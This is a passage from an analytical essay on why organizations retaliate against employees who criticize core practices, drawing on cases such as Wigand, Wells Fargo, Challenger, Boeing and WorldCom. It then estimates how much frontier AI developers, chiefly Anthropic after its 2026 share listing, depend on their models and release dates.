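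Managers may also be protecting themselves. Senior managers have normally approved a core practice, and some may face dismissal or prosecution if it turns out to be illegal. They have a motive to silence a critic even if the company could stop the practice at no cost. INFORMS describes the seriousness factor at the military base as including the power of the wrongdoer, so the result for women might reflect how bad the conduct was or how powerful the wrongdoer was.

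### The people who kept quiet

Surveys of whistleblowers also leave out the employees who said nothing, and a heavily dependent firm may have many of them. *The Sound of Silence*, a white paper from Canada's Public Sector Integrity Commissioner (PSIC), reports that futility and fear of retaliation were foremost in public servants' minds when they stayed silent. Casal surveyed accountants in private companies and analysed the answers of 240 who knew of fraud at work. Their decisions to report or leave depended more on the effect they expected a report to have than on the personal harm they expected.

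Employees who speak up differ from those who stay silent. British Psychological Society coverage of a 2012 study by Miceli and colleagues reports that employees are more willing to act when they have leverage and evidence. *When Would You Do It?* (Masser and Brown, 1996), a questionnaire study of 48 white-collar workers, found whistleblowing more likely where the threat of retaliation was low. If the danger is greatest for critics of core practices, the critics who come forward should mostly be those the company would find hardest to punish.

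An invented example illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 employees know of a bad core practice and 1,000 others know of a bad peripheral one. In each group, half are well protected by their skills or connections and half are exposed. The true effect of dependence is to double the risk of retaliation for protected and exposed employees alike.

| | Risk if they report | Number who report | Number punished |
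|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral practice, protected | 10% | 250 of 500 | 25 |
| Peripheral practice, exposed | 30% | 250 of 500 | 75 |
| Core practice, protected | 20% | 250 of 500 | 50 |
| Core practice, exposed | 60% | 25 of 500 | 15 |

A survey of the whistleblowers would find that employers punished 100 of the 500 critics of the peripheral practice (20%) and 65 of the 275 critics of the core practice (about 24%). The researcher might well dismiss the difference of four percentage points as chance. If everybody had reported, the rates would have been 20% and 40%. Weak survey results are therefore equally compatible with a strong effect and with none. Interviewing silent observers, as Rothschild did, shows who stayed quiet and why, but not what would have happened to them if they had reported.

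### Rival accounts of the motive

Near and Miceli assumed that managers weigh what the organization would lose. Sumanth, Mayer and Kay (2011), in *Why good guys finish last*, accept power and resource dependence as a foundation but think these explanations leave out the psychology of the person who retaliates. One mechanism they add is moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that a harmful act is not really wrong. A manager who has decided that a critic is a troublemaker can ruin her career without feeling he has done anything bad. Moral emotions, such as anger at her supposed disloyalty, may push him further.

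They also draw on system justification theory, which holds that people tend to defend the social systems they live under, sometimes against their own interests. A whistleblower can threaten a colleague's self-image, his group or the whole system he works in, and the colleague may retaliate in ways that look paradoxical to an outsider. At the toy maker, an employee who gets headaches from the catalogue ink might shun a colleague who complains about it. Dependence can't explain his behaviour, because he has nothing to gain from the ink.

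A defender of the dependence argument can reply that dependence is often what makes the threat feel large. People build their careers and their pride around a company's main product, so they take an attack on it personally. In most companies, then, the two accounts predict the same treatment. Their predictions differ when people are attached to a product that makes no money. Suppose the toy maker still sells a few wooden trains a year, at a loss, because the founder carved the first one himself. If an employee wants the train withdrawn because of its paint, the company stands to lose nothing of financial value. Proposition 9 predicts that managers will react mildly, whereas system justification predicts that they may be furious.

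Other organizational scholars object more fundamentally to treating power as a resource that one side has and the other lacks. They draw on the philosopher Judith Butler and on interviews with whistleblowers in several countries to argue that power works through norms about what a sane and loyal employee is like. An organization may present a critic as mentally unstable, then cite the distress its treatment caused as proof. She may partly accept the description because she still wants the organization's recognition.

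This criticism applies poorly to Emerson, who did not treat power as a possession. It also doesn't explain why organizations punish some critics and spare others, as dependence is supposed to. But it does give a reason, missing from Near and Miceli's account, why punishing a critic should reduce the threat she poses. If punishment makes her anxious and erratic, outsiders will find it easier to dismiss her as a witness. Punishing her and attacking her credibility, which Near and Miceli listed as separate responses, may then be one process.

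### What would separate the causes

An experiment can separate explanations that always occur together in a survey. Whistleblowers Blog's *Research points to gender disparities in whistleblower retaliation* describes one in which participants received identically worded objections from either "Kate" or "Kevin". The objections typically concerned morally grey conduct that wasn't necessarily illegal. Kate received more backlash, even when participants believed she had power in her organization, whereas power helped protect Kevin. One participant called her "a petulant little child". Because the wording was the same, the objection itself can't explain the difference.

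The same method could hold the critic constant and vary what the company would lose. Experienced managers might all read the same complaint about the magnets, but half would learn that the set brings in 80% of the company's revenue and half that it brings in 2%. The researcher could also randomly vary how badly the magnets injure children, whether the employee has already gone to a regulator, how easily the company could replace her, and whether the manager approved the design himself. Each manager would then choose whether to withdraw the set or keep selling it, and separately decide what to do with the employee. Random assignment would help separate the effect of dependence on the product from the effects of the harm's seriousness and the manager's own guilt. However, the managers would have no money of their own at stake and might hide what they would really do.

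Researchers could address that weakness by using records of real complaints and events that change one cause but leave the others alone. A cheap substitute for the practice, such as a new glue that fixes the magnets, lowers the company's dependence but doesn't remove the guilt of the managers who approved the old design. New managers who inherit the practice have no guilt to hide, but the company needs the practice as much as before. The table shows how retaliation should change under each explanation.

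| If the main cause of retaliation is | A cheap substitute appears | New managers inherit the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the practice | Falls | Little change |
| Managers' own guilt | Little change | Falls |
| Threat to managers' authority | Little change | Little change |
| Employees' attachment to the existing system | Little change | Little change, if the workforce stays |

To measure retaliation, the researcher would need every complaint a company received, including those that ended well, and the rate at which it dismissed similar employees who had not complained. She would also need enough complaints to detect a difference. If 8% of critics of peripheral practices suffered retaliation, as in the auditors' survey, and 16% of critics of practices the company depended on did, she would need about 260 critics of each kind to meet the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance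 level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect). The 490 auditors would fall slightly short even if half of them had criticized something their company depended on, but most of them were reporting offences like waste and embezzlement.

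## What happened when the criticized practice was a company's main business?

Surveys seldom measured how much the employer depended on the criticized practice, but outsiders can estimate this for a few well-known companies where a disaster, a bankruptcy or a prosecution led investigators to establish who objected and how managers responded. In most of these cases, managers refused to change the practice when an employee first objected, but their treatment of the employee varied much more.

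### A tobacco company and its head of research

Johnson (2002), in *Whistleblowing*, describes the case of Jeffrey Wigand, vice president of research and development at the Brown and Williamson Tobacco Corporation from 1989 to 1993. He earned about $400,000 a year and managed hundreds of scientists and other workers. Wigand tried to develop a cigarette with fewer carcinogens and recommended removing cancer-causing additives from existing cigarettes. The company resisted, and fired him after he confronted the chief executive.

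Cigarettes were Brown and Williamson's main business, but Wigand wanted the company to remove an additive, not to stop selling them. Although that sounds like a smaller demand, the company may still have had a lot to lose. Additives affect taste, and therefore sales. A cigarette advertised as safer would also have implied that the company's other cigarettes were dangerous, which lawyers for sick smokers could have used in court.

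In 1994 Wigand took his allegations to the Food and Drug Administration, and he later testified in lawsuits against the industry, including those that some forty state attorneys general brought to make it pay for smokers' illnesses. Brown and Williamson sued him and publicly attacked his honesty. Its investigators compiled a dossier of about 500 pages on his past, but *Wall Street Journal* reporters who checked it found little or contradictory evidence for many of the serious charges. The company faced a much larger threat during this second round of retaliation than during the first, because it was now exposed to enormous claims for damages and the additives hardly mattered by comparison.

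Wigand's seniority didn't protect him, although Near and Miceli expected firms to spare employees who are hard to replace. A company that has decided against making a safer cigarette has less need for a scientist who wants to make one. A firm that refuses to change a practice may therefore come to depend less on the person who criticized it.

### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo admitted much of what its critics had alleged. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, its retail division, the Community Bank, contributed more than half of all revenue from 2007 to 2016, and in some years more than two-thirds. The division's strategy was cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers, which the bank told investors was the "cornerstone" of its business model. Managers raised the sales targets nearly every year until 2013,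 and thousands of employees cheated, for instance by forging customers' signatures to open accounts nobody had asked for.

The bank didn't depend much on the fake accounts themselves. In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, filed charges against five former executives. According to its *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*, the bank had refunded customers at least $42.9 million by November 2019. That is a small sum for one of the largest US banks. The OCC alleged that the profit came from the pressure to sell, which produced more genuine sales than the bank would otherwise have made. The fake accounts also raised the published number of products per household, which raised the share price. The bank could therefore punish forgery and still protect the sales targets that encouraged it. Between 2011 and 2016 it dismissed more than 5,300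 employees for sales misconduct, almost all in branches.

Some critics wanted the targets themselves changed. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, describes a 2004 report in which internal investigators recommended considering lower targets or none. The 2004 report cited two other banks that had dismissed far fewer people after revising their sales incentives, so Wells Fargo had some evidence that a substitute existed. The directors found no evidence that the recommendation went beyond its first recipients, who included the chief auditor. By 2012 regional executives were regularly telling the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, that the targets were too high, but she was unwilling to make a fundamental change. One witness recalled that she was "scared to death" that ending an annual January sales campaign would hurt the whole year's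 figures.

If dependence on the practice determined retaliation, employees who criticized the targets should have fared worse than those who only reported a forger. But the clearest official finding of retaliation concerns an employee of the second kind. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, also enforces whistleblower laws. It found that the bank dismissed a branch manager in Pomona, California, in 2011 after she reported that at least three bankers under her were enrolling customers in products without their consent (OSHA, 2017). The agency ordered the bank to reinstate her and pay her more than $577,500. OSHA had to find only that her reports contributed to the dismissal, and the bank could appeal.

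Senior critics of the targets seem to have fared better. When the board dismissed four of the division's officers in 2017, it credited other leaders with challenging the targets in good faith. Hope Hardison, the human resources director, complained at a meeting in April 2014 that the division had done almost nothing about the misconduct. Tolstedt called to rebuke her for "bullying" the division's staff, but the next year Hardison became chief administrative officer. The bank could replace a branch manager much more easily than a senior executive, so the contrast fits Near and Miceli's claim about dependence on the employee. The executives who spoke up may also have had the least to fear, since the directors found that even senior leaders in the division were often afraid to disagree.

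Another dismissal at the same bank makes it harder to blame the sales strategy for the Pomona manager's firing. OSHA ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate a Los Angeles-area manager who lost his job after reporting suspected fraud by two bankers he supervised. His award was about $5.4 million, more than nine times the Pomona manager's, and the bank planned to request a full hearing, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Orders Wells Fargo to Rehire Whistleblower, Pay $5.4 Million* (2017). Consumerist's *Wells Fargo Ordered To Rehire Whistleblower, Pay $5.4M In Lost Wages* (2017) reported that OSHA had confirmed his case was separate from the fake-accounts scandal. The bank may therefore have dismissed the Pomona manager for some reason other than protecting its sales strategy, perhaps because both managers had embarrassed their superiors.

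These two cases do not show how common retaliation was. The directors' lawyers looked for a pattern of it and had found none by April 2017, when their review was still unfinished. They asked to interview 11 former employees, and three agreed. The bank's outside employment lawyers examined files on 885 employees. Each had either been disciplined within a year after calling the ethics line under their own name or claimed in the press that the bank had retaliated against them. Eight files raised concerns. But a search of personnel files will tend to miss retaliation, because a careful manager records some other reason for a dismissal.

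At Wells Fargo, a banker who refused to open fake accounts was more likely to miss her sales target, and could lose her job for missing it. In 2012 one employee told Tolstedt and the general counsel that management had raised the goals to the "must cheat to achieve" level, and that staff who cheated would be fired as soon as the bank caught them. The bank could thus remove people who would not go along with the practice without identifying them as critics, and many of them would not appear in a survey of whistleblowers.

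### Launch dates and production rates

Morton Thiokol made the solid rocket boosters for NASA's space shuttle. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, one of its engineers, warned the company's vice president of engineering that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail and kill the crew. On January 27, 1986, the evening before *Challenger* was due to launch, the forecast was far below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature of any earlier flight, and Boisjoly and his colleagues recommended against launching below that temperature. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers discussed it privately. One of them told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching, and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

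The presidential commission on the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Resource dependence originally described this kind of relationship between organizations. NASA also depended on Thiokol, its only booster supplier, but was considering a second one. Morton Thiokol also sold salt and chemicals, so its rocket division had more to lose by annoying NASA than the company's shareholders did.

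Thiokol did not dismiss Boisjoly for objecting that evening. His troubles began after he testified to the commission and gave it his memos. He said managers then cut him off from work with NASA and colleagues shunned him. He went on leave within months, never returned, and later sued the company without success. By the time he testified, Thiokol stood to lose its reputation and future contracts, not just one launch date.

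Allan McDonald, who managed the booster project and had refused to sign the launch recommendation, also lost responsibilities after testifying. Thiokol denied that it was punishing the two men. After the commission's chairman publicly rebuked the company and members of Congress protested, Thiokol put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Outside support may have protected him, but the company also needed someone NASA and Congress would trust to fix the boosters.

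Boeing was also working to a schedule when employees objected to how it designed and built the 737 MAX. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

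Boeing developed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and it became the fastest-selling aircraft in the company's history, with more than 5,000 orders at its peak. Staff put Boeing's profit at $624 million to $780 million a month at peak production. During development, managers put countdown clocks in the conference room where they reviewed the program. The program's general manager said the clocks were meant to generate excitement, but acknowledged they were also about keeping to the schedule. Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer with restricted stock options when the aircraft made its first flight.

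In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, warned the 737's general manager that exhausted workers and pressure to keep up production were endangering the aircraft. He wrote that he would hesitate to put his own family on a Boeing airplane. Five weeks later he met the manager and said the military would temporarily halt production in such conditions. According to Pierson, the manager replied, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to raise production, and Pierson retired early out of frustration.

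Boeing rejected Pierson's complaint but didn't clearly retaliate against him, so the case supports only half of Proposition 9. The company may have had no reason to retaliate. Pierson had complained only internally, and managers had nothing to gain by silencing him if they expected his complaint to change nothing. His retirement also meant they didn't have to decide what to do if he persisted. The crashes don't prove that he was right about the factory, since the committee's staff traced them chiefly to flawed design, wrong assumptions about how fast pilots would react, and poor management and oversight.

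During the design stage, Boeing's managers also rejected engineers' proposal for synthetic airspeed, a safety feature that estimates an aircraft's speed from other measurements when the usual sensors fail. They rejected it because of the cost and because regulators might then have required pilots to train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had designed the MAX to avoid. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who did safety checks on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration said they had experienced "undue influence". These employees were role-prescribed objectors, and Boeing could pressure them without retaliating against any of them.

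A company may also depend much less on meeting a schedule than on the product itself. Halting production for a month would have deferred at most $780 million of profit, and Boeing would presumably have earned most of it later from airlines that had already ordered planes. By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the crashes at $19 billion, or at least two years of profit at the peak rate. An employee who worked on the program's simulators had complained in May 2018 that managers were pressing ahead without seeing that a delay would cost less. Boeing later said that it was confident in the simulators and that these exchanges dated from early in their service life.

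### Two accounting frauds

The dependence argument poorly predicts what happened at WorldCom, a US telephone company whose largest expense was the fees it paid other companies to carry its calls. To hide how badly the business was doing, the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had $3.8 billion of these fees recorded as investments. Most of that cost then did not count against current profits, so WorldCom reported a profit for 2001 instead of a loss. The company needed the fraud to keep borrowing, and it went bankrupt within a month of disclosing it.

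Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, found the entries in the spring of 2002. Sullivan, to whom she partly reported, had angrily warned her off another inquiry earlier that year, and he now asked her to postpone the audit. She went instead to the chairman of the board's audit committee. The directors gave Sullivan a chance to justify the entries, then dismissed him in late June. The company announced the fraud and said its senior managers were shocked. Cooper kept her job for about two more years, but she later described hostility from some colleagues.

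Enron, an energy trading company, treated its critic less well but did not dismiss her. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that did business with Enron and hid its losses, and they earned him more than $30 million. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president who worked for Fastow, wrote to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that she feared the company would collapse in a wave of accounting scandals. Lay met her and asked Enron's regular outside law firm to look into her concerns. In October the firm advised that no wider investigation was necessary, and Enron filed for bankruptcy in December.

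Two days after Watkins met Lay, a lawyer at the firm advised Enron on the risks of dismissing her. He said that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers, but that an employee who lost her job might take her allegations to a regulator. Punishing her could therefore bring publicity and make the practice more likely to end. Watkins later testified that Fastow had wanted her fired and had taken her computer. She had asked to leave his department, and Enron gave her a job in human resources with little to do.

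### Who depended on the practice?

WorldCom depended on its fraud more than Wells Fargo depended on its sales targets, yet WorldCom's directors dismissed Sullivan, the accused executive, and kept Cooper, the critic. One explanation is that the directors depended on the fraud much less than Sullivan did. They hadn't taken part in it, whereas he faced prison if it came out. After Cooper explained the accounting entries to them, they couldn't let the fraud continue without joining it. The table lists who seems to have had the most at stake in each case and who decided how to treat the critic.

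| Critic | Who had most at stake in the practice | Who decided | Outcome for the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wigand | The company and its top managers | Top managers | Dismissal, then lawsuits |
| Pomona manager | The retail division's leaders | Managers at the bank | Dismissal |
| Boisjoly | The rocket division | The division's managers | Exclusion, then departure |
| Pierson | The 737 program | The 737's general manager | Ignored, then early retirement |
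| Watkins | The finance chief and the company | The chairman and company lawyers | A marginal job |
| Cooper | The finance chief and the company | The audit committee and board | Kept her job |

Cooper did best, and hers is the only case in which independent directors received the complaint directly and decided what to do. But her case also differs from the others in ways that might each have protected her, even if the directors had wanted to hide the fraud. Her job was to look for such entries, and they were in the company's own books. WorldCom's new outside auditors also knew of them by then, so punishing her would not have kept the fraud secret. A new chief executive had also taken over two months earlier. He inherited the company's need for the fraud but, unlike Sullivan, was not guilty of it. Her treatment therefore fits the explanation that managers retaliate to protect themselves at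 least as well as it fits the resource-dependence argument.

At Wells Fargo, too, the executives had more at stake than the board. Growth in cross-selling affected Tolstedt's pay. When the directors found in 2017 that they had cause to dismiss her, she lost stock options worth about $47.3 million, on top of $19 million in unvested shares. The directors eliminated the targets, and the new chief executive accepted their findings in a statement from Wells Fargo (2017). But they acted only after the bank settled with regulators in September 2016, when they first learned how many employees it had dismissed. In May 2015 managers had told them that 230 employees had been dismissed, but had not given them the division-wide total they had asked for.

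Directors who depend less on a practice can't protect a critic they never hear from. Tolstedt and her risk officer worked to keep problems from reaching the directors. The bank's auditors had duties similar to Cooper's but, unlike her, did little to get around this. In January 2025 the OCC issued final decisions against three former executives. It concluded that two of them, the chief auditor and a senior colleague, had failed to escalate the misconduct, and that the colleague had not kept his independence from the division he audited.

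A board can be as dependent as the company's executives, since directors may hold large stakes in the company or owe their seats to its founder. Wells Fargo's directors admitted that they should have pressed the chief executive harder to replace Tolstedt in 2015, when they already doubted her. A board's independence seems to help most when a critic can reach the board without going through the executives she is criticizing.

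### Famous cases and ordinary ones

Most of these cases are famous because the critic's warning came before a catastrophe or a criminal case. If *Challenger* had landed safely, few people would know Boisjoly's name. Journalists and film-makers also choose among many stories. Johnson reports that *60 Minutes*, which broadcast Wigand's interview, received hundreds of approaches a week from people who wanted to expose wrongdoing. A firm that quietly corrects a dangerous product or frightens its critic into silence rarely becomes a case study.

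This selection also means that nearly all the cases involve practices important to a company. They can show what happens when dependence is high, but not whether employers treat other critics better. Johnson's accounts of two critics of US military purchasing help a little. Tom Reay, who was in charge of electronic repairs on a navy ship, reported that a contractor was charging $18 for light bulbs he could buy for 15 cents. The navy sent him a $500 award. Nancy Kusen, a contracting officer, reported overcharging by another supplier, and her managers lowered her appraisals and denied her a promotion. An independent review later supported her, and the Defense Department removed four managers for reprisals. The military could have saved money by listening to either of them, so dependence on the practice can't explain why it treated them differently. Unlike Reay, Kusen had accused managers of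 ignoring the problem.

A frontier AI developer deciding whether to release a model is in a position more like Thiokol's or Boeing's than WorldCom's. Cooper could point to entries in WorldCom's ledger that the directors could not lawfully let stand. Boisjoly, at Thiokol, could only predict that the seals might fail. Earlier shuttles had landed safely with damaged O-rings, so managers could cite a record of success. They could lawfully go ahead and might have thought the risk acceptable. An employee who objects to a model's release often has the same difficulty as Boisjoly.

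An employee who asks for a delay may also be asking for much less than one who exposes a fraud. WorldCom could not correct its accounts without revealing that it was failing, whereas a company that postpones a launch keeps the product. The company depends on the launch date only as much as it would lose by waiting, and that loss varies with how soon a customer or competitor would respond. Managers may overestimate the loss when a deadline is close. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, who were only asking them to wait for warmer weather.

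## How much do frontier AI developers depend on their models and release dates?

To estimate how much a frontier AI developer depends on a model and its release date, an outsider needs to know how much of the company's revenue and valuation depends on its newest models, what a delay would cost, and what the company could sell in the meantime. The evidence is best for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had to publish its accounts before listing its shares on November 19, 2026.

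### Revenue from the newest models

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells them shares, on October 26. A November 2 amendment put third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). US rules require an independent audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but not of the latest quarters. The last audited figure is therefore the 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter was higher than that.

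OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Without a prospectus, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's statements and on leaks about its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Fortune (2026) cited a run rate of $25 billion reported in February, and warned that OpenAI and Anthropic calculate theirs differently. On September 29, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, a similar measure, near $70 billion. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

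| | Latest figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue for 2025 | $4.59 billion | Audited annual accounts |
| Anthropic, revenue for July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company-stated |
| Anthropic, purchase and lease commitments | $895.4 billion | Company-stated |
| Anthropic, value at the offer price, November 18 | About $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options | Price investors paid |
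| OpenAI, annual recurring revenue, September 2026 | Near $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI, valuation sought, September 2026 | About $1.4 trillion | Press report |

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* comes closest to measuring dependence on new models. It reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter, and that the company earns "substantially all" of its revenue from AI.

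The 80% of revenue that came from newer models overstates what Anthropic would have lost without them, because many customers would have kept paying for the previous model. If half of the revenue from newer models would have stayed with older ones, a developer with a $70 billion run rate and no new model for six months would lose 40% of that run rate, or $28 billion a year. The one-half is an assumption, and no developer has published a figure that could replace it.

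Anthropic's third quarter gives a little evidence of how much a developer depends on its models. Its revenue grew by about 145% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes part of the slowdown to the quality of its models relative to its rivals'. He writes that people disliked several of its releases and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, though he also mentions claims that sales are seasonal. If he is right, falling behind for a few months slowed Anthropic's growth, but its revenue still rose by more than $5 billion in the quarter.

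### Valuation

At the offer price, investors valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Most of that value must therefore come from future sales, largely of models Anthropic has not yet built. If a delay made investors even slightly less confident about those models, it could cost the company's owners far more than the lost sales, since a 1% fall from $1.5 trillion is $15 billion.

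Anthropic's valuation also moves for reasons unrelated to release dates. In October some investors cut their estimates from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). On November 19 the shares opened at $111.50, against an offer price of $83, valuing the company again at around $2 trillion. With movements this large, an outsider could hardly tell how a month's delay had affected the price, and managers who feared a fall could not easily test whether they were wrong.

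The people who run Anthropic also own shares in it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders must wait up to 365 days to sell theirs, while other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. The founders therefore have more reason to care about next year's share price than this month's, and a short release delay should matter less to them than the quality of the next few models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a trust that elects a majority of the directors and whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

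### Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, and Microsoft earns most of its from software and cloud computing. If Alphabet postponed its next Gemini model by a month, people would still click on the advertisements beside their search results. Yeni Şafak contrasts these companies with Anthropic, which has no such business to cushion a downturn. Alphabet also has a hedge against its own models doing badly, since its stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price and Anthropic expects to buy an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of computing capacity from Alphabet.

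Revenue may understate how much these companies depend on AI. If people start asking chatbots the questions they used to type into a search engine, Alphabet could lose some of its advertising unless it has a good chatbot. Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from investors this autumn, and Yeni Şafak reports that Meta and Google were both raising money to expand their data centres, so investors' confidence in their AI plans matters to them.

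A division of a large company can also depend heavily on one product, as the rocket division of Morton Thiokol did even though the company also sold salt. The head of an AI laboratory at Alphabet or Meta may have as much at stake in the next model as the founder of a start-up. If that person decides how to treat a critic, the company's advertising revenue may not protect the critic from retaliation.

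### What a month's delay costs

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the lead in capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. A developer that delays a model that would take the lead by a month may therefore lose more than half of its time in the lead.

A run rate of $70 billion is about $5.8 billion a month. If the new model would add 10% to that, delaying it by a month would lose about $0.58 billion in revenue. The 10% is an assumption, and the table shows how the loss changes with it.

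| Revenue the new model would add | One week's delay | One month's delay | Three months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.07 billion | $0.29 billion | $0.88 billion |
| 10% | $0.13 billion | $0.58 billion | $1.75 billion |
| 30% | $0.40 billion | $1.75 billion | $5.25 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter growth works out to about 14% a month from all causes, including new customers and more computing capacity, so a single model would have to be unusually successful to add 30% at once.

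The cost would be higher if customers left during the delay and stayed away. Anthropic's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, and many customers could cut their spending at any time, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). At a $70 billion run rate, the top five would be worth an average of about $3.5 billion a year each, or six times the cost of the month's delay. But customers who left could also return easily, and few seem to leave for good. For every $100 that customers spent with Anthropic a year earlier, the same group now spends roughly $900, even counting those who left (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). Their spending grew while the lead changed hands every couple of months for much of that year.

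Anthropic's contracts for computing capacity make it more dependent on its income. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), about $447.5 billion of its $895.4 billion in commitments falls before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion within 12 months of September. That $69.8 billion is about what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It must make many of these payments whether or not it uses the capacity, though it can cancel some of the contracts.

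A month's delay would not endanger these payments. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion more from the share sale. Several months without a competitive model would be harder to survive, because the payments continue for years. In the terms of the 1985 argument, Anthropic's critical resource is a steady supply of new models rather than any one release date.

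Delaying a release can even save some money. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter mainly because it bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. A developer short of capacity could serve other customers with the capacity it had reserved for the new model, and so buy less short-term capacity.

The delay may also prevent a larger loss. If a dangerous model could cost its developer $19 billion, as the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing, a month's delay at $0.58 billion would pay for itself by cutting the chance of that loss by about three percentage points. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people harmed by its models could sue. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much those lawsuits could cost.

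Managers may still believe that delay hurts the business. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that safety measures may slow the company's progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His promise suggests that he expects delay to hurt the business.

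### What a developer can sell in the meantime

The easiest substitute for a new model is the old one. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and they can keep using the current model while they wait. But old models lose value quickly. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, and an Epoch AI estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best paid ones by about four months. An old model is therefore a good substitute if a release is delayed by a month, but a poor one if the delay lasts a year.

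A developer can also give the new model to a few customers first. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave a model to selected partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, so that they could fix weaknesses in important software before attackers found them. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue run rate had reached $30 billion by then, up 58% in March alone. So Anthropic could hold back its best model and still grow very fast, though it might have grown faster by selling the model to everyone. If the partners were customers who brought in a quarter of revenue, and the model raised every customer's spending by 10%, the developer would forgo about $0.44 billion in a month of limited access, compared with $0.58 billion if no customers had access.

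If only one of a model's abilities is dangerous, the developer can release the model without it. Suppose hacking ability accounts for 5% of the extra revenue a new model would bring. The developer would then forgo about $29 million in revenue by blocking hacking requests for a month.

These substitutes lower dependence only if they would satisfy the critic. An employee who fears that customers will misuse a model may accept limited access. One who fears that the model will act on its own inside the company's systems would not, because the company would still be running it. She objects to the model's existence, and the company has a much poorer substitute for the model itself.

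### A ranking of what employees might criticize

The ranking below is a judgement, because no developer publishes what it would lose by giving in to each kind of criticism. The amounts are based on the $70 billion run rate and the assumptions described above.

| Target of the criticism | If the critic gets her way | Best substitute | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship training run | The company loses a generation of models, perhaps $28 billion a year | A later or smaller run | Very high |
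| Release date | It forgoes about $0.58 billion for each month of delay | The old model, or limited access | Moderate |
| Single feature | It forgoes perhaps $29 million a month | The same model without the feature | Low |
| Side contract | It loses one customer, often worth less than 0.02% of revenue | Other customers | Low |
| Test documentation | It pays for some staff time | Corrected documents | Very low, unless corrections delay the release |

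The safest judgement in the ranking is its first place, cancelling a training run. The company loses every product it would have built on the result. It also loses a tool for its own work, since Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. A company that only postpones a release can still use the model internally. Mowshowitz thinks the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use its models to build better ones, and he reads the prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. A critic who wants a training run stopped is therefore attacking the company's strategy as well as its next product. Asking for the run to start a month later, with better safeguards, is a much smaller demand.

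Features fall in the middle of the ranking, but a developer depends on some more than others. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software, so an employee who wanted Claude to stop writing code would be criticizing the main product, even if she called coding a feature.

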